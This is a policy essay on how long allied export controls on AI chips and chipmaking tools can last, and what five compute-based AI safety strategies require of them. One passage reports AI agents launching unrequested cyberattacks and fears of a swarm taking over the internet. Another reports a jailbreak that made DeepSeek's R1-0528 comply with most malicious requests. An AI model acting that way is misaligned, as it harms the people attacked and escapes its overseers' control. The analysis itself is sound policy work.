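# How long allied chip controls can last, and what that means for governing AI through compute

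## What compute-based AI governance asks of chip-supplying states

Compute governance means steering artificial intelligence by controlling the computing power, or compute, that AI systems depend on. Developers train frontier AI, the most capable general systems, on tens of thousands of specialised chips. Those chips and the machines used to make them come from firms in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Governments there can block sales or attach conditions to them, and so affect who can build frontier AI at all. The United States and some of its allies already block sales of the best chips and chipmaking machines to China, largely for military reasons. Many proposals for making AI safe will work only if these controls last as long as each proposal requires.

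### Why compute looks governable

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) sets out the standard argument for governing AI through compute. AI systems have three technical inputs: data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, so once somebody publishes them, copies spread at almost no cost and no regulator can recall them. A chip, by contrast, is a physical object that only one developer can use at a time.

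The paper draws four properties of compute from this contrast. Large AI clusters are detectable because they draw dozens of megawatts and fill buildings up to several football fields in size. Chips are excludable because whoever holds one can stop everyone else from using it, if necessary by unplugging it from the network. They are quantifiable because an inspector can count them and look up how many operations a second each performs. Lastly, very few firms dominate the key steps of production. This last property matters most internationally, because a state cannot deny anyone a good that a dozen other states sell.

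Compute also has to matter enough to be worth controlling. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute behind notable AI systems doubled about every six months, growing by a factor of about 350 million in 13 years, as developers kept finding that more compute improved performance.

### The supply chain and who controls it

Engineers first design a chip's circuits in specialised software. A fabrication plant, or fab, then builds the circuits on a disk of silicon called a wafer. IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, an explainer from an AI policy think tank, counts hundreds of process steps on dozens of different machines. Most of the steps repeat one cycle. A deposition tool lays down a thin film, a resist-processing tool coats the film with light-sensitive material, a lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto it through a stencil (the photomask), and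 an etching tool carves the pattern in. In the final step, packaging, a fab joins the finished logic chip to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply data fast enough to keep the chip from sitting idle.

Lithography is the hardest of these steps to copy. In *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), Fedasiuk and Torres write that the newest machines vaporise 50,000 droplets of tin a second to make extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. These machines cost $150–400 million each. The older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres, and the better "immersion" models print finer patterns by putting water between the lens and the wafer.

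The shares in the table below come from Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, whose industry data date from about 2021, and from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. The memory and packaging entries draw on Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

| Step | Controlling country | Firms and shares | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design of AI chips | United States | Nvidia, over 90% of data-centre graphics processors | Sastry and colleagues |
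| Design software | United States | 96% | Lin |
| Fabrication | Taiwan | TSMC, about 90% at advanced nodes | Epoch AI |
| EUV lithography | Netherlands | ASML, all of it | Fedasiuk and Torres |
| Immersion DUV lithography | Netherlands, then Japan | ASML about 90%, Nikon most of the rest | Lin |
| Deposition | United States | Applied Materials and Lam Research, 91% of plasma tools | Lin |
| Etching | United States and Japan | US firms 84% of one main type, Tokyo Electron 60% of the other | Lin |
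| Resist processing | Japan | Screen and Tokyo Electron, 96% | Lin |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea, then United States | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Epoch AI |
| Advanced packaging | Taiwan | TSMC | Epoch AI |

A chokepoint is a step that so few suppliers control that they can deny it to others, and a large market share does not always create one. Japan has 88% of the market in machines that move wafers around a fab, but Lin points out that the machines are fairly simple and that several countries, including China, already make some. American dominance in design software has not stopped other countries from designing chips, and software is easier to move than large machines. The strength of a chokepoint depends on how long a replacement would take to develop. For EUV, IAPS estimates that ASML spent 17 years and €6 billion on development.

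The scarce component also changes from year to year. For the big American chip designers, it was packaging until early 2025 and has been memory since. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027. A strategy that relies on whichever input is scarcest may therefore depend on Taiwan one year and South Korea the next.

### Finished chips and the machines that make them

A supplier can withhold finished chips or the tools that make them. Withholding chips takes effect almost immediately, as it did with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which buyers need as a finished component. By Epoch AI's estimate, Samsung shipped about 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, worth roughly $1.4 billion. New American controls then effectively closed the Chinese market, and the share of world supply going to the four leading US designers jumped the next quarter. Smuggling weakens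 such controls, because chips are small and valuable.

Controls on chipmaking tools take years to have their full effect. Chinese fabs can keep making chips with the machines they already have, so withholding new ones first slows their expansion and only later leaves them a generation or two behind. Still, tools make up 70–80% of the $10–20 billion cost of a new fab, according to IAPS, and no one builds a modern chip industry without them. Tool controls also determine how long chip controls stay useful, because refusing to sell China finished AI chips would do little harm to it if it could make good ones in quantity.

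In October 2022, the United States cut off China's access to eleven types of advanced chipmaking equipment for which no foreign substitute existed at the time. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, a 2023 analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, judged that China would probably need decades to replace that equipment by itself, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. A Dutch or Japanese firm normally has little reason to spend billions developing a rival to an established American machine. But if the American firm is barred from China, the newcomer has that whole market to itself, and filling the gap is known as backfilling. The estimate of decades was a guess, and China has since got further than many expected on older tools, but the gap between the two estimates is why the United States needs Dutch and Japanese cooperation. Park (2026),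 in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, extends the point to South Korea and other makers of memory chips.

The refusal also costs those allies revenue. The Netherlands and Japan remain China's main foreign sources of critical chipmaking machines by shipment origin, KrASIA found in Chinese customs data, while direct imports from the United States fell by more than a third in 2025, to about $2 billion. ASML made nearly $12 billion from China in 2024, over a third of its revenue. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports that the company expects that share to fall to about 20% in 2026.

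### National, joint and extraterritorial controls

The simplest export control is a national one, in which a government requires a licence for goods leaving its territory and then refuses to grant it. The Dutch government has granted no licences for EUV machines bound for China since 2019. Japan has required licences for 23 categories of chipmaking equipment since July 2023, formally for every destination, as the market researcher TrendForce notes. A national control is easy to enforce, but the government that made it can also drop it on its own.

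States can also agree on controls together. The formal venue is the Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, in which more than forty states coordinate lists of sensitive goods. It decides by consensus and Russia is a member, so IAPS sees limited scope for new controls there. In practice, states have turned to small, informal agreements instead, such as the understanding that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached in January 2023. Joint controls of this sort still depend on national law, so each state has to write its own rules, and nothing forces it to keep them.

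An extraterritorial control does not need the ally's consent. Under the American foreign direct product rule, Washington claims authority over machines made abroad with American technology, software or tools. A Japanese firm that builds a machine with American software would need an American licence to ship it to China. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote a rule of this kind specifically for chipmaking tools, in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). Its tests include whether the tool is on a list and whether the seller knows that it is going to Macau or to a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, as Torres Trade Law's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access to Semiconductor Technology* explains. Japan and the Netherlands got exemptions. In exchange, Washington expected them to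 announce their own controls, according to The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024). The rule therefore served partly as a threat to get allies to adopt national controls.

The MATCH Act, a bill now before Congress, would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing chipmaking tools in China, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. After that, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to the allies' equipment itself. The Dutch foreign ministry called such measures "unacceptable between partners", and the Dutch trade minister told parliament in late November 2026 that the country "will not be dictated to". Fedasiuk and Torres, who want much tighter controls, also treat extraterritorial controls as a last resort. Such controls may well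 work legally, since Cymer, a Californian firm, makes light sources for ASML's machines. But they bind an unwilling ally only while its machines contain American parts, and they give the ally a reason to replace those parts.

### What the governance proposals assume

Sastry and colleagues list three things that control of compute could give a government: visibility of who is building what, influence over how AI capability is allocated, and the power to enforce rules. Visibility needs the least help from abroad, because a government can order its own cloud companies to report large training runs without any ally's cooperation. Some of the enforcement ideas need much more. One is to build chips that cannot link up into very large clusters; another would let a risky training run start only if several parties consent. A chip with a built-in restriction is worth less to its buyer than the same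 chip without one, so the scheme fails once anyone sells comparable chips unrestricted. Treaty designs such as Haydn Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, which is modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, also depend on suppliers being able to keep refusing chips to states that don't join.

The 2024 paper presents these ideas as possibilities, and its nineteen authors disagreed about which were desirable. They also identified weak points: better algorithms, training spread over many small sites, and a Chinese supply chain free of American involvement, which they thought denying China chips might encourage. Since then, the argument that compute matters has held up better than the argument that it can be controlled. CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) still treats compute as the driver of AI progress, even though the Chinese company DeepSeek roughly matched an OpenAI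 reasoning model a little over four months after that model's release. It also describes smuggling that erodes the American lead, and close to $100 billion in Chinese state investment in chips.

American policy has also changed. The 2023 executive order that made developers report large training runs, which Sastry and colleagues used as a leading example, lasted until January 2025. The government also withdrew a rule, issued that same month, that capped chip exports to most of the world. American policy therefore relies more on denying chip exports to China than it did in 2024.

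Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that chips that measure their own use in a way a treaty partner could trust do not yet exist. Ansari cites an estimate that the leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that the chips would take four more years to spread widely enough. The mechanism could therefore work only after five and a half to eight years. Ansari argues that the concentration of chipmaking that makes the plan feasible is shrinking over the same period.

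### Required time and holding time

The *required time* is how long a given AI safety strategy needs the chokepoint to work. For the chips Ansari discusses, it is at least five and a half to eight years. The *holding time* is how long the chokepoint actually works. A strategy can rely on chip controls only if the holding time is at least as long as the required time.

Holding time can end in three ways. The coalition may break, because a member loosens its controls or quietly stops enforcing them. The target may find a substitute, either by making the denied goods itself or by getting the same result from other inputs. Or the denied items may stop limiting what AI can do. Whichever comes first ends it:

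holding time = min(time until the coalition breaks, time until substitution, time until the denied items stop mattering)

Because the shortest term sets the limit, better alliance diplomacy adds no time if substitution arrives first. The terms also affect each other. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, says that limiting sales would push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster. ASML has an interest in saying so, but Sastry and colleagues worried about the same incentive.

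The third way chip controls could stop working, and the easiest to overlook, is that training a model takes less compute over time. CNAS cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability halves every eight months. At that rate, a training run that takes 64,000 chips today would take 1,000 of the same chips in four years. This alone could defeat a strategy that aims to keep a particular dangerous capability out of reach. It would do less damage to a strategy that aims to keep a rival behind the frontier, because frontier models keep using more compute.

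EUV lithography shows that a chokepoint can fail even when every ally upholds it. The Dutch ban has held since 2019, and ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China. Yet in 2022 SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, produced and sold 7-nanometre-class chips, which are good enough for AI work. It used immersion DUV machines of a kind ASML could legally sell, and exposed the most critical layers of each chip two, three or four times where an EUV machine would need a single pass. This is slow and wasteful, and for SMIC's next generation, at 5 nanometres, Fedasiuk and Torres give costs 40–50% above TSMC's and yields as low as 20%. Chinese firms still bought close to 90 suitable machines in 2024 alone. The EUV ban therefore worked for about three years as a way to deny China 7-nanometre chips, but it has not yet failed as a way to keep China's supply of AI chips far below that of the United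 States. IAPS expects Chinese output in 2026 to be 1–2% of what American companies produce.

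## How long the controls must hold under different AI safety strategies

At least five AI safety strategies depend on chip controls. Some need them for a few years, one may need them for decades, and others need them with no obvious end. The duration depends on what the chokepoint is for, who has to go without chips, and what would have to happen before suppliers could safely start selling again.

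How long the controls must hold depends on when the lead is needed as well as how large it must be. If the United States wants to be 18 months ahead of China in 2028, the controls have to hold until 2028 and probably for much of the following 18 months.

### Keeping a lead until transformative AI arrives

The simplest strategy is to stay ahead of China until AI becomes powerful enough to transform economies and armies. The fullest recent case for it is *2028* (2026), a policy paper by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic expects such AI to arrive by 2028 and wants American models to be 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones by then. In May 2026, it estimated the American lead at several months or more.

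Authoritarian governments have always needed large numbers of people to watch and police everyone else, and Anthropic argues that AI could do that work instead. It also expects AI to quickly shift the military balance, since a government with a model that can find software vulnerabilities could use it within weeks. The argument most relevant to safety is that if Chinese labs are close behind, American companies will feel pressed to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate. A large American lead would ease that pressure, and Anthropic thinks it would also give Washington more influence in safety talks with Beijing.

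Chips matter to this strategy because, Anthropic argues, Chinese labs already have the talent, data and energy to build frontier models but lack compute and the money to pay for it. It says they have stayed close by smuggling chips, by renting them in data centres in Southeast Asia, and by distillation, in which they open thousands of fraudulent accounts on an American model and train their own models on its answers. Anthropic wants governments to stop all of this and to tighten the controls on chipmaking tools, including the servicing of DUV machines. If the loopholes stay open, it expects Chinese models to be only a few months behind in 2028. The strategy therefore needs the coalition to survive for a couple of years and its members to agree to more than they have so far.

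On this schedule, transformative AI arrives one to two years after December 2026. The controls would have to last longer than that, because a lead is only useful once transformative AI exists. In Anthropic's good scenario, China matches the American models of 2028 in 2029 or 2030, and democracies use the time in between to secure their networks and set the rules for advanced AI. The controls would then have to last two to four years from December 2026. They might not have to last quite that long, because a Chinese lab that could suddenly buy all the chips it wanted would still need time to install them and train a model.

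If denial fails early, Anthropic foresees a close race, a much stronger Chinese cyber force, and cheap Chinese AI spreading through poorer countries. This would be a setback for the strategy but not a total failure, because a nine-month lead still has some value, though less than an 18-month lead.

The value of any lead is disputed. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities the lead is in and how a slightly better model would produce military domination when manufacturing, energy and logistics also matter. Anthropic partly agrees, saying that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster. Anthropic also competes with Chinese labs, so it has a commercial interest in keeping them short of chips. The figure of 12 to 24 months is therefore best read as a target that nobody has shown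 to be sufficient.

### Spending the lead on safety work

American companies could also use up their lead on purpose. If they are a year ahead, they could in principle slow down for most of a year to work on safety and still not fall behind.

In September 2026, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing AI development. Amodei gave two reasons. AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, and in what Amodei calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents had launched cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei thought that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent the time on alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

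Amodei also worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. If that counts as the critical level, AI would reach it between spring and autumn 2027, and a delay of a year or two would move that to between spring 2028 and autumn 2029. The allies would have to keep refusing to sell chips until then, including while American companies slow down to work on safety.

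The American lead is too small for a slowdown of a year or two. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a pause and wants the United States to seek coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". In a passage from the same essay that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Such a slowdown would use up all of that lead and probably more, unless the larger lead that Anthropic hopes for comes first or China slows down too.

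It also estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. No single company can use the national lead to slow down on its own, because its American rivals would overtake it long before China did. This weakens the argument that a lead over China relieves the pressure to race. Amodei's plan therefore has companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and some of those agreements would need government support to be legal.

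Smaller measures use up less of the lead but also gain less time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, modelled several of them for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. One is a rule that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for AI research. If it took effect in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. In Lifland's model, this delays dangerous capabilities by two or three days because other research continues, though Lifland suspects the true figure is slightly higher.

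Their deeper disagreement is about how hard alignment is. Amodei thinks a year or two of extra work would help a great deal. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so the United States will probably need a deal with China. The AI Futures Project's preferred plan depends on a joint regulatory regime with China, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes. If talks fail, the fallback is for the United States to develop AI as slowly as it can without losing to China, while also trying to slow China down. Chip controls matter most in that fallback. But if Lifland is right about alignment, the lead would be too short to make the risk very small, however strictly the allies enforced the controls.

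### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang instead assume that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything. It would sabotage the rival's project with cyberattacks on the training run or, if those failed, attacks on the data centre itself. States that understand this should be deterred from trying. The proposal is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

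Deterrence between the United States and China requires each side to be able to see what the other is building and attack it, but it doesn't require China to go without chips. Chip controls matter more for the other half of the plan, nonproliferation, under which states would track AI chips much as they track fissile material and keep them away from terrorists and rogue states. The controls also help keep the dangerous projects few and large, which makes them easier to find.

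This arrangement has no built-in end, since either side could make its bid in any year. If denial fails early, deterrence between the superpowers might last for a while, because their largest data centres would still be easy targets. But it would not deter a small group whose location nobody knows.

This strategy also conflicts with the first. To its rivals, a state trying to secure a commanding lead looks much like one bidding for dominance, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rivals to sabotage such bids.

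### A long halt under treaty

Some people want AI development to stop well short of superintelligence until someone knows how to build it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a draft treaty to do this. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that. Runs of more than 10²² operations would need approval and monitoring.

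Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their peak 8-bit speed, they would take about two years to reach the banned scale, which is why the drafters can leave such small clusters unmonitored.

The United States and China would lead this treaty together, so suppliers would refuse chips and chipmaking tools to states that stayed out, and no longer to China. Because only a few factories make the chips, inspectors could also count new ones as they left the factory.

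Scher and colleagues say that the halt could last "potentially decades". Their conditions for ending it include an alignment field that has been solving problems successfully for years, a consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, because nobody knows how hard alignment is. They also want time to deal with unemployment and concentrated power. They advise preparing for a long halt and shortening it later if leaders come to think that a shorter one is safe. That seems reasonable, but it means that nobody can say in advance how long the halt must last.

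Chip controls alone could not support such a halt, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of threefold a year, which compounds to a hundredfold in a little over four years. By the fifth year, anyone could use a training run of under 10²² operations, too small to need approval, to match the 10²⁴-operation runs that the treaty had banned at the start. A single discovery could speed this up. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of progress. The draft therefore also bans much AI research, a step its authors regret but consider necessary.

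Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a "Compute Pause Button", a temporary halt to training above a compute limit. They would enforce it with export controls, chip production quotas and hardware that refuses to exceed the limit. As algorithms improve, a panel of experts would keep lowering the limit, guided by capability tests. This would work for some time, but if the limit keeps falling, it will eventually reach the computers that ordinary people own.

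If the drafters are right about superintelligence, an early failure would be much worse under the treaty than in a contest for a lead, because a single project anywhere could be fatal. Scher and colleagues also foresee a subtler failure, in which leaders fear a secret project so much that they abandon the treaty and build superintelligence themselves. The draft lets existing chips keep running, so a country that left could move quickly. Scher and colleagues think rebuilding might take a decade or more if the treaty instead dismantled the chips and the factories. Members could still respond to a breach with sanctions, and then with more forceful ways of disrupting the project.

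### Keeping dangerous capability from small actors

Terrorist groups and small states can't train frontier models today, partly because they can't get enough chips. Keeping them from doing so is an indefinite task that gets harder every year.

If the compute needed to train a dangerous model keeps falling threefold a year, a model that takes 64,000 chips today will take only 16 in about seven and a half years. Sixteen is the most that Scher and colleagues would let anyone own without monitoring. If the trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually be enough. The researchers doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

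Small actors may not need to train their own models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), others can run it on far fewer chips than were needed to train it. Anthropic points out that Chinese labs often publish their models' weights, and that users can then remove the safeguards. Some of these models have weak safeguards to begin with. When a US government centre used a common method of bypassing them on DeepSeek's R1-0528, the model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

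To work indefinitely, the strategy would therefore have to keep chips from everyone outside trusted sites and stop every capable developer from publishing dangerous weights. A more modest aim is to delay small actors until defences are ready. This may well be achievable for cyberattacks. Anthropic gave selected partners early access to its Mythos Preview model in April 2026, and Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in a single month than in all of 2025. If defenders always get such models first, they may be able to repair most weaknesses before attackers can exploit them. Where attack continues to take fewer resources than defence, the controls would have to last as long as the threat, and Scher and colleagues name biological weapons as a possible example.

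### The yearly risk each strategy can afford

All the required times below run from December 2026. A treaty's clock would start later, when the treaty took effect.

| Strategy | What the chokepoint is for | Required time | Who goes without chips | If denial fails early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a lead | American models 12–24 months ahead when transformative AI arrives | 1–2 years until it arrives, 2–4 to use the lead | China | A closer race |
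| Spend a lead | Room for American companies to slow down | About 1–3 years on Amodei's view, many years on Lifland's | China | Companies must choose between safety work and staying ahead |
| Deterrence | Dangerous projects few and visible, chips out of rogue hands | No end date | Rogue states and terrorists | Projects that nobody can find or threaten |
| Long halt | No training above a fixed scale | Potentially decades | States outside the treaty, and all unmonitored sites | One project could build superintelligence |
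| Deny small actors | Time for defences, or permanent denial | Until defences are ready, if ever | Everyone outside trusted sites | Attackers get the capability before defenders are ready |

A simple model helps to compare these. Suppose that the controls have the same probability *p* of failing in every year. The chance that they last *n* years is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 90% chance of lasting the whole period, *p* can be no higher than 1 − 0.9^(1/*n*). This works out at about 5% a year over 2 years, 1% over 10 years and 0.35% over 30. In the other direction, a given yearly risk leads to these chances of lasting:

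| Yearly risk of failure | 2 years | 10 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 90% | 74% |
| 5% | 90% | 60% | 21% |
| 10% | 81% | 35% | 4% |
| 20% | 64% | 11% | 0.1% |

A coalition with a 10% risk of failing each year would have a decent chance of lasting long enough to keep a lead, but almost no chance of sustaining a 30-year halt. The yearly figure has to cover all three ways the controls can stop holding: defection by allies, Chinese substitution and the declining importance of the denied chips. For a ten-year strategy, these risks together can total no more than 1% a year.

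It would be very hard to show that any coalition is that safe. The broad American controls date from October 2022, and four years without a collapse is weak evidence, because even a coalition with a 16% yearly risk of collapse would last four years about half the time.

A 90% chance of the controls holding may not be enough, either. Scher and colleagues call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. The treaty's members could still step in if denial failed, so failure wouldn't necessarily lead to extinction, but people who share their fears would presumably want better odds. For the controls to have a 99% chance of lasting 30 years, their yearly risk of failure would have to be about 0.03%.

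The model's least realistic assumption is that the yearly risk stays constant. Substitution is unlikely in the first year and becomes more likely as Chinese firms gain experience. If the yearly risk starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point each year, the controls have a 97% chance of lasting two years but only a 57% chance of lasting ten. The political risk may instead fall as the controls become routine, or jump with an election or a war over Taiwan.

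The model also treats failure as a single, final event, but a control can fail only in part, as the EUV ban has so far. Governments can also restore a control they have dropped, although they can't take back the chips sold in the meantime.

Uncertainty about the yearly risk somewhat raises the estimated chance that the controls will last a long time. If the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1% or 10%, the chance of lasting 30 years is 39%, nearly all of it from the 1% case. Using the average risk of 5.5% gives only 18%, and both figures are far below 90%.

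### What shorter AI forecasts change

How long the controls must hold to keep a lead depends on when powerful AI arrives, and some prominent forecasters have moved that date a lot this year. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace an AI company's programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that their timelines had become only slightly shorter.

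Then METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In August, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance even in the most aggressive version of the group's model. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They see a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

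If they are right, the controls need to hold for only another year or so to reach the point where a lead matters most. Over that period, even a 10% yearly risk of failure is tolerable. A strategy of spending the lead on safety work would also need the controls for less time, because the extra year or two of work would start sooner.

Which controls matter also depends on how soon advanced AI is expected. Restrictions on chipmaking tools work too slowly to have much effect on the supply of chips in 2027, so controls on finished chips, memory, smuggling and rented data centres matter much more on that timescale. Closing the data-centre route is mostly up to Washington. The House of Representatives passed a bill to do so in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but as of May the Senate had not, according to Anthropic. If advanced AI does arrive soon, keeping a lead may therefore depend less on Dutch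 and Japanese willingness to keep restricting tools than the usual debate suggests.

If dangerous AI arrives early, governments mostly have less time to prepare for a long halt. The halt has to begin before dangerous systems exist, and it ends when people have solved alignment and the other problems, however long that takes. A late start also makes the treaty harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues note that once someone has trained a model that is dangerous to run, governments have to control running AI as well as training it. Fast progress could shorten the halt only if AI systems did much of the alignment research, and Scher and colleagues consider it irresponsible to count on this. Denying access to small actors has to start sooner if forecasts shorten, but it doesn't end any sooner.

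Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. In a survey of April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, gave a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, according to Lee (2026) in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. Under the panel's demanding definition, the AI has to beat the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a human costs. If transformative AI is that far off, keeping a lead until it arrives means holding the controls for about 23 years, with a yearly risk of failure below half a percent. Keeping a lead, the easiest of the five strategies, would then be about as demanding as the long halt.

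Recent experience favours the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against the past 18 months and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events and some of whom sit on the LEAP panel, were among the furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. But one group's forecasts moved by more than a year within 2026, so a government that relaxed its controls because 2027 looked certain would be taking a large risk, since the forecast might move again.

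### Whether the need ends when transformative AI arrives

Keeping a lead may require chip controls to hold even after transformative AI arrives, though so far the need for them has seemed to end there. Anthropic itself warns that calling the competition a race gives a false impression of a finish line, and describes it instead as "an ongoing contest for advantage". If so, it isn't clear what would allow the suppliers to end their controls in 2028 or 2030.

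Anthropic argues that a lead in AI helps to widen itself. More compute lets a lab run more experiments and find better algorithms, and as AI takes over research, better models help build their successors. A large lead would also attract partners and talent, and make China more willing to accept American terms. If the lead does grow by itself after 2028, it might not matter much if the controls then lapse.

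The same mechanism can also make chips more valuable after transformative AI arrives. When AI systems do the research, more chips give a country more researchers, so a rival short of both could catch up quickly once someone sold it chips. China would want the chips more, and suppliers could charge more for them. On this view, the coalition would come under the greatest strain in the years after transformative AI arrives, when, under the simple version of the strategy, the controls should no longer be needed.

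Which of these is right depends on how fast the leader extends its lead compared with how fast a well-supplied follower catches up, and nobody has measured either for AI that does its own research. In Anthropic's good scenario, democracies would need to use their lead before China catches up to secure something that will outlast it, such as secure networks or an agreement with Beijing. If they don't, the allies will have to keep the controls in place for another decade or more, and the yearly risk of failure they can accept will drop from 5% to 1% or less.

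## Why sanctions coalitions hold or break: theory and statistical evidence

Nobody has measured the yearly risk that the chip coalition will break. The nearest we have to a base rate comes from political scientists, who have coded well over a thousand cases of economic sanctions since 1945. They call the states that restrict trade *senders* and the sanctioned state the *target*. Their findings apply only partly to chip controls, because most of the sanctions they study aim to extract a concession and chip controls do not.

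### Joining a coalition and staying in it

Countries imposing joint sanctions first have to agree on what to withhold and who bears the cost. Each then has to keep its word while its own exporters lose sales. Fearon (1998) called these stages bargaining and enforcement in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*. Bargaining resembles a coordination game in which every member prefers some deal to none, but they disagree about which. Enforcement is closer to a prisoner's dilemma. All the members do better if everyone refuses to sell than if everyone sells, but each does better still by selling while the others refuse.

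The United States, Japan and the Netherlands settled a bargaining problem when they reached an understanding on chip controls in January 2023, but whether the Dutch government still refuses licences in 2028 is an enforcement problem. Solving one problem can make the other harder. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* (Drezner 2000) points out that states hold out longer for good terms when they expect a deal to last, so allies would presumably bargain harder over thirty years of controls than over two.

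*Instrumental or Symbolic?* (Walentek, 2019) summarises Lisa Martin's work, which is mainly about how a leading state recruits other states into a sanctions coalition. The rest of this section is about whether those states stay in it.

### Why an informal coalition may do worse than one state

By 2000, at least four statistical studies had found that the most successful sanctions had the least cooperation among senders. No study had found a significant link between more cooperation and more success. This was odd, because more senders should do more damage to the target.

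Drezner considered three explanations. Governments might build coalitions mainly for the disputes that matter most to both sides, where the target was never going to yield. Or the senders might be able to agree only on a broad principle, such as respect for borders, and then be unable to compromise on it. Drezner settled on the third explanation, that coalitions break up after they form.

States are more willing to impose sanctions when others join in, so a large coalition can form even if each member cares only a little. Exporters in those countries lose money and lobby to end the sanctions, and their case gets stronger the longer the target goes without changing its behaviour. Once one member gives in, the others expect more to follow, and nobody wants to be the last to resume trade. Drezner calls this backsliding. Threats to punish a defector don't help much, since the remaining members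 have less reason to carry them out once it has left.

The target can foresee all this, so it waits instead of conceding. Although a lone sender does less damage, Drezner thinks it works better than a fragile coalition because it is less likely to change its mind, so the target takes it more seriously.

Drezner's example is the American grain embargo on the Soviet Union after the invasion of Afghanistan. Eight days after President Carter announced it, Canada, Australia, Argentina and the European Community promised not to exploit it. A few days later, the Soviets offered Argentina 25% above the market price. Argentina dropped out and signed a five-year export deal in April 1980. Australia and then Canada also began selling more, and the Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tonnes of grain that year. President Reagan lifted the embargo three months after taking office.

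Drezner argues that an international organisation can make backsliding less likely without punishing anyone. It can pass money to wavering members, as happened with Jordan and Turkey during the sanctions on Iraq. Its regular meetings reassure each member that the others are keeping to the sanctions, and leaders can cite its mandate when their own exporters object. A member that leaves the coalition also damages an organisation it values for other reasons.

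### Testing the argument

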